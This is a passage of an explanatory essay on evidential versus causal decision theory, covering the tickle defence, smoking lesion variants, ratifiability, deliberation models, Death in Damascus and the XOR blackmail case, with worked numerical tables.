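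Some evidentialists think EDT doesn't need the tickle defence. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a post on an online forum, denies that the defence applies to the standard medical cases and argues that evidential reasoning wins in them anyway. An evidentialist who agrees can point out that abstainers are much healthier on average, just as one-boxers are richer. But she can't then use medical cases to persuade others of EDT, since most people think that Susan should smoke.

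### How well must she know herself?

The second premise is more demanding than it looks. Suppose that Susan's sense of whether she has the urge is right 95% of the time, that her errors are unrelated to whether she smokes, and that the same is true of the 1,600 people in the study. It would then seem to 670 smokers and 130 abstainers that they have the urge. About 599 of those smokers (89%) have the lesion, compared with 89 of those abstainers (68%). The gap is smaller than before but still far more than 1.1 points. If it seems to Susan that she has the urge, smoking has a news value of −796 and abstaining one of −619, so under EDT she still abstains.

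Her introspection would have to be right about 99.8% of the time to reverse this. If smoking were worth 100 to her instead of 10, about 97.7% would be enough. The defence therefore requires almost perfect self-knowledge when the harm is large and the pleasure is small, as in most medical cases.

Schwarz's main criticism of Ahmed's chapter is about this premise. Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that an agent without full information about her own beliefs and desires could not apply a decision rule. Schwarz calls this confused, because EDT and CDT require an agent to choose whatever is best according to the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she could do so reliably without being able to say what they are. Earlier in the book, Ahmed treats beliefs and desires as a kind of summary of an agent's preferences. Schwarz points out that this does not imply that she knows them.

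One of Ahmed's two further replies is that an agent who didn't know about her desire would discover it by deliberating. As she comes to expect that she will smoke, she learns what she wants, and the act then gives her no further evidence about it. Schwarz thinks this discovery comes too late to help. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and the news value of abstaining is undefined because she gives abstaining zero probability. While she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news.

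Ahmed's other reply is an argument by contradiction. Suppose EDT tells Susan to abstain, she knows smoking is worse news than abstaining, and she knows she would abstain only for that reason. If she abstains, she learns that she acts on news value, which has nothing to do with the lesion. So abstaining isn't good news about the lesion, which contradicts the assumption that smoking is worse news.

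Schwarz tries to construct a case to which this argument doesn't apply. In his "Smoking Lesion 2", a gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Susan has only a mild desire to smoke and lacks the gene, but she doesn't know this about herself.

To put numbers on it, let smoking be worth 2,000 to carriers and 10 to everyone else, and let everybody follow EDT. If all carriers smoke and nobody else does, the news values are:

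| | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| For a carrier | 2,000 − 900 = 1,100 | −10 |
| For anyone else | 10 − 900 = −890 | −10 |

Carriers therefore smoke and everyone else abstains, as we assumed. This perfect correlation holds among people who all follow EDT carefully, so Susan cannot dismiss it as a fact about people who choose for other reasons. She gives up a harmless pleasure for evidence that she is not a carrier, though smoking would not have made her one.

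Ahmed's argument does not apply, because Susan doesn't know how strongly she wants to smoke, and so doesn't know whether smoking would be worse news by her own standards. Schwarz admits he isn't fully convinced the case is coherent, and it is certainly odd that someone could have such a violent craving, or lack it, without noticing. He answers the charge that the case is unrealistic by saying that EDT is in trouble if it gives clearly bad advice in any case we can coherently imagine.

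### Causes that bypass her motives

The first premise fails if the hidden cause affects the act without affecting what the agent believes or wants. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that influences whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Two people might then want and intend the same thing, but the one with the gene would be more likely to smoke.

Ahmed answers that this misdescribes the person's options. If something beyond her control can stop her from smoking even when she intends to, she can choose only whether to try. Smoking may be evidence of the gene, but trying to smoke isn't, because the gene doesn't influence trying. Under EDT, then, she should try to smoke. Schwarz accepts this answer.

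The tickle defence does not help if the cause affects how the agent reasons. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses a lesion that changes people's decision rule. Everyone has the same desires, but people with the lesion follow CDT and smoke, while people without it follow EDT and abstain. Susan has no tickle to notice, because her desires are the same whether or not she has the lesion. According to Neal, Ahmed thinks such a case is impossible. Neal concedes that it is outside common experience, but points out that strokes and brain injuries can profoundly change how people think. He expects most people would still judge smoking to be right.

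If Susan were certain which rule she would follow, she would have her evidence about the lesion before she acted. Her act would add no further evidence, so both theories would favour smoking. The case therefore requires her to be unsure how she will finally reason, which is not far-fetched for someone still undecided between EDT and CDT.

In Neal's version of the story, Susan can also pay a small fee to find out whether she has the lesion. According to CDT, this would waste money, because she should smoke whatever the result. But if only people inclined to follow EDT would pay, paying is as good a sign as abstaining that she doesn't have the lesion, and the probability that she has it is 0.2 in either case. Once she knows the result, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she will smoke. Paying and then smoking has a news value of −178 minus the fee, compared with −188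 for abstaining without a test. Under EDT, she would therefore pay up to 10 for the test, even though she would smoke whatever it showed. Neal finds this clearly irrational.

Ahmed replies to this kind of argument when discussing a similar test in Newcomb's problem. He argues that the agent's act is a symptom before the test but not afterwards, so she faces two different problems and may rationally treat them differently. This position is consistent, but it relies on the claim that symptoms matter to choice, which the critic denies.

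### A correlation that survives introspection

A third way to block the defence is to stipulate that the act and the lesion go together. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a version in which an honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. Even if she knows her own mind perfectly, as long as she trusts the predictor and is uncertain what she will do, the probability of the lesion is 1 if she smokes and 0 if she abstains. With the earlier payoffs, smoking has a news value of −890 and abstaining one of −10.

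The tickle defence fails in this case, so it doesn't make EDT agree with CDT everywhere. But the case is a weaker objection to EDT than the original lesion case. Medical cases were persuasive because they needed no predictor and nearly everyone agreed about them. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor is reliable may well be willing to abstain here for the same reason.

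### Robots that do not know what they want

Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory and AI, thinks the original smoking lesion is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others, but people who followed EDT and knew the statistics would not be inclined to smoke. He therefore built a stronger version in which the correlation arises among agents who all follow EDT and cannot notice a tickle.

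His agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other combines those beliefs with a utility function to choose an act. The first part cannot access the utility function or observe the second part's operation. So the robot acts on its desires but has no beliefs about them except those it can infer from its acts.

Half the robots are smoke-lovers, for which smoking is worth 10. For the rest, smoking costs 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not, and every robot counts its own destruction as a loss of 100. The payoffs are:

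| | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, which the hunter destroys | −90 | −100 |
| Other robot, which the hunter spares | −1 | 0 |

Each robot also acts at random occasionally, so both acts always have some probability. Suppose the robots that dislike smoking therefore smoke 1% of the time. If the smoke-lovers also smoked only 1% of the time, smoking would be no evidence of being on the hunter's list. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and not smoking at −50, so it would smoke. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being on the list. The value of smoking would fall to about −90 and the value of not smoking would rise to about 0, so a smoke-lover would not smoke.

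The smoke-lovers settle between these extremes, at the point where smoking raises a robot's probability of being on the list by 10 percentage points, an increase that exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. With these numbers, they smoke about 1.5% of the time. The other 98.5% of the time, they give up 10 units of utility by not smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT choose to smoke and are 10 units better off.

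Demski admits this is a bad way to design an agent, but he thinks it is a fair model of one aspect of people's ignorance about their own values, and perhaps of some AI systems. Like Schwarz's second lesion, this design removes the knowledge that the tickle defence depends on.

One reply in the discussion of Demski's post is that not knowing one's own utility function causes trouble for CDT too. In a modified version of the story, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking still gives a smoke-lover 10, but any robot that smokes and survives becomes terribly sick, which lowers its utility by 100. The hunter destroys only smoke-lovers, so they never live to become sick. By a smoke-lover's own utility function, smoking is worth 10 if the robot is on the list and −90 if it isn't, and not smoking is worth 0.

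A smoke-lover that follows CDT and gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it doesn't smoke. It would smoke only if it were more than 90% confident that it was a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that other robots have no reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. It therefore values smoking at nearly 10. Here EDT gives the better result, because smoking reveals a desire that the robot could not otherwise detect.

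Another participant defended CDT's answer by retelling the story with a magic sword. The sword helps good people do heroic things and curses evil people with permanent itching. Someone who believes that most people are evil, and cannot tell which kind she is, seems right to leave the sword alone. She might infer that she is good from a warm feeling at the thought of heroism, but the case rules out information from introspection.

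The original reply also traces the problem in Demski's case to how a smoke-loving robot values smoking. When the robot considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover, it still counts the pleasure of smoking as 10. If it instead used the utility function it would have in each case, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and not smoking −50. Both kinds of robot would do this calculation and smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of which kind a robot is, and EDT and CDT would agree. However, each robot that dislikes smoking would lose 1 unit of utility by doing so.

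Demski's case shows that EDT can go wrong for agents who lack access to their own desires. It is less clear that such agents should prefer CDT, which gave the smoke-lovers worse results in the second story. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* reports that the philosopher Andy Egan claims, more generally, that anyone with a counterexample to EDT can systematically turn it into a counterexample to CDT.

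### Does the defence lead to two boxes?

If EDT permits Susan to smoke once she knows her motives, it might also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger imagines an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million is in the opaque box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no more evidence about the box. More realistically, the predictor might have studied her motives, which she can observe too. If those motives screen off her choice from the box's contents, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act she considers, so EDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000, as CDT does.

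Eells and Jeffrey welcomed the result because they wanted EDT to respect causal intuitions. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (2023) lists their kind of response, on which an ideal agent who applies EDT properly takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, alongside "stonewalling", in which evidentialists simply take one. Eells held that a sophisticated agent always has the evidence she needs in a "metatickle", a proposition about her own beliefs and desires.

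Evidentialists who follow Eells can no longer argue that EDT makes people richer in Newcomb's problem, because they will usually leave with $1,000, as causalists do. They also have to explain why anyone should adopt EDT if it gives the same advice as CDT whenever agents know themselves well enough.

Ahmed wants to keep the tickle defence in medical cases and still take one box in Newcomb's problem, which is possible because the two cases can differ in structure. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, say it is unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem. Neal stipulates that in Newcomb's problem nothing the agent knows about herself, including how her deliberations are going, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. If her motives screened off her choice from the prediction, she would be facing a different problem. In Newcomb's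 problem, then, the predictor must be responding to something she cannot find by examining her motives, such as how she will reason from them.

The same is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Schwarz says is the only realistic kind of Newcomb problem that Ahmed accepts. Two prisoners may be alike in how they think as well as in what they want. So even if one of them knows exactly what she wants, her decision to stay silent can be evidence that the other will stay silent too.

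But an evidentialist who takes one box for this reason also has to abstain from smoking in Neal's version of the smoking lesion. The common cause there also works through how people reason, so her act would still be evidence about the lesion even if she knew her desires. Ahmed avoids having to abstain only by denying that a lesion could work that way.

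## Can deliberation itself bring the two theories into agreement?

The tickle defence assumes that an agent knows her own motives before she chooses. In the early 1980s, Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells tried to get this self-knowledge from deliberation itself. An agent learns about herself as she deliberates, and if she learns enough, she may learn nothing more from her act. Both kept EDT's conditional probabilities and tried to use them to reach the verdicts of causal decision theory, such as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

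### Deciding and performing

Jeffrey's proposal, in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, separates a decision from its performance. Someone might decide to take one box and then, through some slip, take both. As long as such slips have some probability, she can ask how good each performance would be if she had finally decided on a particular act. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it:

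V(a | decision for a) ≥ V(b | decision for a), for every alternative b.

Suppose Newcomb's predictor detects decisions and is right 99% of the time. If the agent has decided on one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, whatever her hand then does. If she has decided on both, it is 1% likely to be full. The news values are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Given a decision for one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
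| Given a decision for both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each row, so it is the only ratifiable act. Ordinary EDT treats deciding and performing as one event, so it compares the $990,000 at the top left with the $11,000 at the bottom right. Jeffrey's test compares only performances that follow the same decision. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Jordan Howard Sobel quotes Jeffrey's "romantic" version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

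The test gives this answer only if the decision screens off the performance from the prediction. Bas van Fraassen suggested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which it doesn't. In his version, anything that stopped one prisoner from confessing after she had decided to would probably stop the other too. In Jeffrey's figures, each prisoner loses 4 if both confess and 1 if both stay silent. A prisoner who has decided to confess should therefore expect to lose about 4 if she goes through with it and about 1 if something stops her. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, although staying silent is. Jeffrey still thought she should confess, and he acknowledged in the same edition that his test didn't work in every case.

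Newcomb's problem has a similar variant, in which the predictor foresees the movement of the agent's hand, even when it slips and doesn't carry out her decision. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, whichever she has decided to do, so only one-boxing is ratifiable.

Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's story is plausible. A stroke could prevent a prisoner from carrying out her decision, but she has little reason to think that either both prisoners would have a stroke or neither would. She can't appeal to a change of mind either, because the test supposes that her decision is final. Sobel still counts the case against Jeffrey's rule because the case is possible. The variant with the boxes avoids this coincidence, since it requires only a predictor who is good at foreseeing what people do as well as what they decide.

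### How an inclination becomes evidence

Eells kept the rule of maximising news value and argued that a careful agent would apply it with different probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, her deliberation would go like this:

1. She starts out undecided. She thinks the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if she takes one box and 1% likely if she takes both, so she leans towards one box.
2. She notices that she is leaning this way. The predictor's forecast depended on the same features of her mind that make her lean, so her inclination is evidence that he predicted one box.
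3. Now that she has taken her inclination into account, the act itself gives her less evidence. The probability that the box is full if she takes one box and the probability that it is full if she takes both move closer together.
4. She recalculates the news values, adjusts her inclination, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

Her inclination is a metatickle, evidence she gets about the hidden cause from her own deliberation. Eells thought that by the end of deliberation, this evidence would screen off her act from the prediction. Jeffrey similarly wrote in 1981 that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not on those she started with.

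The argument depends on step 3. The difference between the two news values is

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × [P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes)] − $1,000.

If the agent learned only how likely she was to choose each act, and the two conditional probabilities stayed at 99% and 1%, the expected value of taking one box would remain $979,000 higher than that of taking both, and she would become certain of taking one. She prefers both boxes only when the two probabilities differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

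### Skyrms's model

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how deliberation would close the gap. Brian Skyrms tested their idea in 1982 with a model of deliberation, which Huttegger reconstructs. Let x be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. Under Skyrms's "law of motion", x rises while taking both boxes has the higher news value, falls while taking one box does, and stays constant when the two are equal. Skyrms also assumed that the gap between the conditional probabilities shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

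For illustration, suppose the gap is 3.92 × x × (1 − x), which is 98 percentage points when she is evenly undecided and zero when she is certain. The gap equals a tenth of a point when x is about 0.03% or 99.97%. Between these values, taking one box has the higher news value, so x falls. Below 0.03%, her act is such weak evidence that taking both boxes has the higher news value, so x rises again. Unless she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will take both boxes, she settles at 99.97% confidence that she will take one.

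Skyrms described this agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The agent hasn't quite settled on taking one box, but she is very far from the causalist's answer, which is to take both.

Eells replied in 1984 with a model that dropped the law of motion and gave the agent a sense of urgency, so that she would avoid remaining undecided as time ran out. Huttegger objects that whether someone hurries or procrastinates is not part of her beliefs or her preferences over outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. He also finds it unclear why urgency would push her towards taking two boxes rather than one.

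### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger keeps the law of motion and changes Skyrms's other assumption. In Skyrms's model, an act stops being evidence only as the agent becomes certain what she will do. Huttegger sees no reason for this link, since an agent could learn everything about her motives and still be undecided. He lets the two conditional probabilities change independently of x. They move towards each other as long as they differ, and stay equal once they are equal. If deliberation is smooth and nothing else affects it, then from almost any starting point the agent becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

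Suppose that each round of reflection halves the gap:

| Rounds of reflection | Gap between the probabilities | Lead of one box in news value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 points | $979,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 points | $29,625 |
| 9 | 0.19 points | $914 |
| 10 | 0.096 points | −$43 |
| 15 | 0.003 points | −$970 |

For nine rounds the agent becomes more confident that she will take one box. After the tenth, taking both boxes has the higher news value, and her confidence begins to fall. Skyrms's agent stops deliberating when the two values are equal. Huttegger asks why she should stop there, since her act is still evidence about what is in the box and she could learn more by reflecting. In his model the balance is fragile, because if that evidence weakens even slightly further, taking both boxes has the higher value.

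With these prizes, the two probabilities have to come very close before the theories agree, though Huttegger notes that they don't have to become exactly equal. After five rounds, reflection has removed about 97% of the original gap between them, but the expected value of taking one box is still almost $30,000 higher than that of taking both.

Huttegger also accepts that deliberation may not bring the two theories into agreement. The agent might believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by deliberating. Her act would then remain evidence about what is in the box, and she might take only one box. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing only on the basis of her beliefs, desires and the decision rule she endorses. In his view, the theories conflict only for agents who expect hidden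 factors to influence what they do.

Lewis had already objected to this kind of restriction. He granted that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, since its followers have to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, and he treats whether real people can follow either one as a separate question.

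That is a fair reply if the aim is to compare ideal agents. But Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to stop recommending one box, and it still recommends one box to agents who cannot see everything the predictor sees. CDT recommends both boxes to everyone. Huttegger's result also doesn't apply to Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, in which deliberating never changes how accurate the agent thinks the predictor is.

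### When neither act dominates

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates, so once the agent's act is no longer evidence about what is in the opaque box, she takes both whether she thinks that box is full or empty. Sobel argues that Eells's defence works only because the problem has a dominant option, and he offers the Popcorn Problem as a case without one.

A woman in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal "POPCORN!!!" on the screen when, and only when, there is some left, and that she will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences her. Going is therefore strong evidence that there is popcorn. Sobel only ranks the outcomes, but these utilities fit his ranking:

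| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the lobby | 10 | −10 |
| Stays in her seat | −5 | 0 |

Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance of popcorn overall, a 99% chance if she goes and a 1% chance if she stays. The news value is 9.8 for going and −0.05 for staying. The causal expected utility is −9.6 for going and −0.1 for staying, so according to CDT she should stay, and Sobel thinks this is plainly right.

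If she deliberates as Eells recommends, she leans towards going, takes this as evidence of popcorn, and leans further. Reflection may eventually stop her act from being evidence about whether there is popcorn, but by then she is nearly certain that there is, so she goes. Jeffrey's test doesn't help either, because going is ratifiable and staying is not. If she decided to stay and then found herself going anyway, she would suspect that the signal was influencing her, which would be evidence of popcorn.

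An evidentialist could reply that if the woman goes to the lobby because of a calculation rather than a signal, her going is poor evidence that there is popcorn. Sobel anticipates this reply and suggests another basis for the same probabilities, in which the manager is a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn only when he expects customers to want it. This version blocks the reply but makes Sobel's verdict less obvious. The woman thinks there is no popcorn mainly because she expects to stay in her seat, and a causalist who expected to go would think there was popcorn and would go.

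Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, uses a case with a "nice demon" to prove that no general reconciliation is possible. The demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is correct, she receives 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. She is certain that the prediction is correct and 90% confident that the demon predicted the first act. The second act has the higher news value (2 against 1), but the first has the higher causal expected utility (0.9 against 0.2).

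The proof assumes that her conditional probabilities change smoothly and that her deliberation never exposes her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. She initially gives zero probability to a mismatch between her act and the prediction. If deliberation raised that probability, someone could get a bet on a mismatch from her for nothing now and sell it back to her later at a profit. So she has to remain certain that the demon predicted correctly, and the news values of the two acts stay at 1 and 2 until she chooses. Their causal expected utilities are 1 and 0 if she settles on the first act, and 0 and 2 if she settles on the second, so they don't match the news values in either case.

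Skyrms admits that this argument may not be decisive, since a defender could deny that a suitably rational agent would start with such probabilities. The argument also assumes that the agent is certain the demon is right. But *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) likewise concludes that ideal followers of EDT and CDT would act differently in some problems where no act dominates, even if they attended to their metatickles.

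### Death in Damascus

In other problems, whichever act the agent decides on, she would prefer to have decided on the other. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* traces to Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. A woman meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down where he will be, using a very reliable prediction of where she will go, and she dies if they are in the same city. Surviving is worth 10 to her and fleeing costs 1:

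| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flees to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If Death's predictions are 99% reliable, staying has a news value of 0.1 and fleeing one of −0.9. She will probably die either way, so under EDT she stays and saves the cost of the journey. To apply Jeffrey's test, suppose that Death predicts her decision:

| | Stays | Flees |
|---|---|---|
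| Given a decision to stay | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Given a decision to flee | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable, so someone who must choose a ratifiable act has no permissible option. A causalist has a similar problem, because as she becomes confident that she will do one, the other looks better.

Skyrms discusses a "mean demon" problem with the same structure. If the agent could decide by tossing a coin, and the demon couldn't predict how it would land, tossing it might be ratifiable. But tossing the coin might carry a penalty, or the demon might foresee the result, so Skyrms doesn't think we can assume that a ratifiable act always exists. He suggests that an agent who realises that no act is ratifiable "may as well forget about ratifiability" and choose the act with the highest current expected utility, even though she expects to regret it.

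Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, asks whether Huttegger's model can reconcile the two theories here. Causalists themselves disagree about the right answer. Gibbard and Harper accept that neither choice is stable, while James Joyce's theory recommends a mixed act, in which a chance device decides, using probabilities that give staying and fleeing equal causal expected utility. Khan takes Joyce's answer as the target and puts the required probability of fleeing at 0.474. The payoffs above and a 99% reliable Death give 0.449 instead, but Khan's argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

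Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and f the probability that he is there if she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f.

The two are equal when s + f = 0.9. Khan represents the possible states of deliberation as points in a cube whose dimensions are s, f and the agent's probability of fleeing. The points where s + f = 0.9 form a "plane of indifference". The agent becomes more inclined to stay on one side of this plane and more inclined to flee on the other.

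Huttegger requires s and f to move towards each other but doesn't specify where they meet. Khan considers it plausible that they meet at their average, since both starting figures reflect Death's reliability and the agent has no reason to trust one over the other. In that case, their sum never changes, and she can never cross the plane.

| Starting probabilities that Death is in Aleppo | s + f | Final probability, whatever she does | Final V(stay) | Final V(flee) | Result |
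|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% if she stays, 99% if she flees | 1.00 | 50% | 5 | 4 | She stays |
| 1% if she stays, 80% if she flees | 0.81 | 40.5% | 4.05 | 4.95 | She flees |

Her starting probabilities therefore determine what she does, and she becomes certain of one act where the causalist remains undecided or randomises. In Newcomb's problem, the boundary depends on the difference between the conditional probabilities. Deliberation shrinks that difference, so two-boxing always comes to look better to her. In Death in Damascus, the boundary depends on a sum, which deliberation need not change.

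For the agent to reach Joyce's answer by deliberating, two further conditions would have to hold. The probabilities would have to meet somewhere other than their average, and her inclination would have to change at exactly the right speed to reach the required chance of fleeing just as her act stopped being evidence. Khan says such a reconciliation "appears forced".

The first row of the table is also odd because the woman ends up certain that she will stay, yet gives Death only a 50% chance of being in Damascus, although she began by thinking him 99% reliable. If she still trusted his predictions, she would expect him to be in Damascus and would want to flee. Even odds also appear in the simplest version of Huttegger's model for Newcomb's problem. He calls them an artefact and removes them with a more general version. This doesn't change the result, because taking both boxes is better whatever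 the agent believes about their contents. But what the woman should do depends on where she thinks Death is.

### Is it still evidential decision theory?

Sobel describes Jeffrey's rule as a revision of EDT, not a defence of it, because it replaces "maximise news value" with "make ratifiable decisions". He considers the revision fairly conservative. Jeffrey wanted to avoid causal notions, and his rule adds only the idea that a decision is distinct from the act that follows it.

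Skyrms thinks that even this much requires causal judgement. His own definition of ratifiability separates acts from states that the agent cannot influence, which are much like Lewis's dependency hypotheses. An act is ratifiable if, supposing she does it, it has at least as high a causal expected utility as any alternative. This version handles van Fraassen's prisoners as Jeffrey wanted. If one prisoner's confession is evidence that the other confesses too, then confessing has a utility of −4 and silence would have had a utility of −10, so confessing is ratifiable. But Skyrms points out that anyone who has already identified those states can simply choose the act with the highest causal expected utility. Jeffrey had hoped to do without the distinction between acts and states the agent cannot influence, but the version of ratifiability that avoids causal notions gives what he considered the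 wrong answer to van Fraassen's case.

Eells's original proposal has a better claim to be EDT. The agent still maximises news value, and deliberation changes only the probabilities she uses. Huttegger's model keeps this feature, since his added assumption concerns how her beliefs develop, not what makes a choice rational. But because the assumption concerns only her beliefs, the model cannot guarantee causal verdicts. In Newcomb's problem, his agent takes both boxes if she believes that reflection has uncovered nearly everything the predictor knew about her, but may take only one if she doesn't.

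## Does the theory pay for good news?

The tickle defence and Eells's account of deliberation both deal with cases in which a hidden cause influences the agent's choice. An act can also become evidence through a message that someone sends the agent only if her act and some state of the world fit a certain pattern. Once she has the message, her act is evidence about the state. Critics of EDT have used this to build cases in which it seems to recommend paying for nothing but good news.

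### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who wants money and has a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will refuse. The letter explains all this.

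The name comes from "exclusive or", which in logic means "one or the other but not both". In *Termite dilemma*, a short online entry, Yudkowsky objects that the case isn't what people normally mean by "blackmail". The predictor did not put the termites there and makes no threat.

If he never makes mistakes, there are four possibilities:

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
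| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |

Someone who has received the letter must be in the top left or the bottom right. So

V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000

and under EDT she pays. It makes no difference how unlikely termites were before the letter came.

But the payment does nothing about termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them, and compare 1,000 homeowners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse:

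| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters the predictor sends | 990 | 10 |
| Average loss among those who get a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among everyone | $10,990 | $10,000 |

The two groups have termites equally often. The people who would pay get their letters when their houses are fine, and paying costs them an extra $990 each on average.

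A causal agent refuses to pay. If p is her present probability of having termites, refusing has an expected utility of −p × $1,000,000, and paying is $1,000 worse whatever p is. An agent who follows functional decision theory also refuses. She asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere that someone runs or models it. The procedure's answer affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites.

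Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two agents would explain their refusals differently. Suppose each has termites, gets the letter and refuses to pay. The causal agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had both the letter and the termites, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The functional agent thinks that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and not sent her the letter.

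She would pay even if the predictor were fallible. Suppose 1% of houses have termites and he is right 99% of the time, both about people who would pay and about people who would refuse. The probability of termites is then about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so the news value is about −$1,102 for paying and −$500,000 for refusing. She would still pay if he were right only 51.3% of the time.

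### Why knowing her motives gives little help

Unlike the smoking lesion, termites don't influence what people choose, and a homeowner's willingness to pay becomes evidence about them only once the letter arrives. Similarly, if a friend tosses two fair coins and truthfully reports that exactly one landed heads, you can look at either one and know how the other landed, though neither affected the other and they have no common cause.

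Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that the tickle defence does not help the homeowner. She may know that she is the kind of person who pays, and infer that her house has no termites, but she still believes that if she refused, it would turn out to have them. They think the only way to stop her from paying is to make her certain that she won't, so that she has no probabilities conditional on paying. Citing James Joyce, they argue that a theory that needs this kind of help cannot be the correct theory of rational choice.

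Their conclusion depends on how the predictor works. If he relied only on motives she could also observe, she could work out what he had predicted and infer from the letter whether she had termites. Paying would then give her no further evidence about termites, so she would refuse under EDT. Jeffrey's ratifiability test also favours refusing if the predictor foresees her decision but not a slip in carrying it out. However, the case stipulates a predictor who accurately predicts what she actually does, and neither repair works against him.

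### Could the reader of the letter be a simulation?

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, considers the possibility that the predictor knows what the homeowner will do because he simulates her. In that case, a simulated homeowner reads a simulated letter, and the simulation works only if she can't tell she is in one. So anyone who reads the letter should be unsure whether she is the real homeowner. Treutlein thinks this uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless", or closer to following the policy that looked best before the letter came. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the stronger claim that this uncertainty would make both EDT and CDT updateless.

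Suppose that the predictor always runs one simulation of her reading the letter, that the real and simulated homeowners make the same decision, and that both care only about the real one's money. Whether this changes EDT's advice depends on how she should form beliefs about whether she is the real homeowner or the simulated one.

The standard puzzle about such beliefs is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

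A halfer reasons that the simulation always happens, so someone reads the letter whatever the homeowner would do and whether or not there are termites. Reading it therefore gives her no new information, and the probability of termites stays at 1%. A thirder weights each possibility by the number of readers it contains. If the homeowner pays, there are two readers when the house is fine and one when it has termites, so the probability of termites is 0.01/(0.01 + 2 × 0.99), or about 0.5%. If she refuses, the counts are reversed and the probability is about 2%.

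| | V(pay) | V(refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| She is certain that she is real | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| She may be simulated, and is a halfer | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
| She may be simulated, and is a thirder | −$6,020 | −$19,802 |

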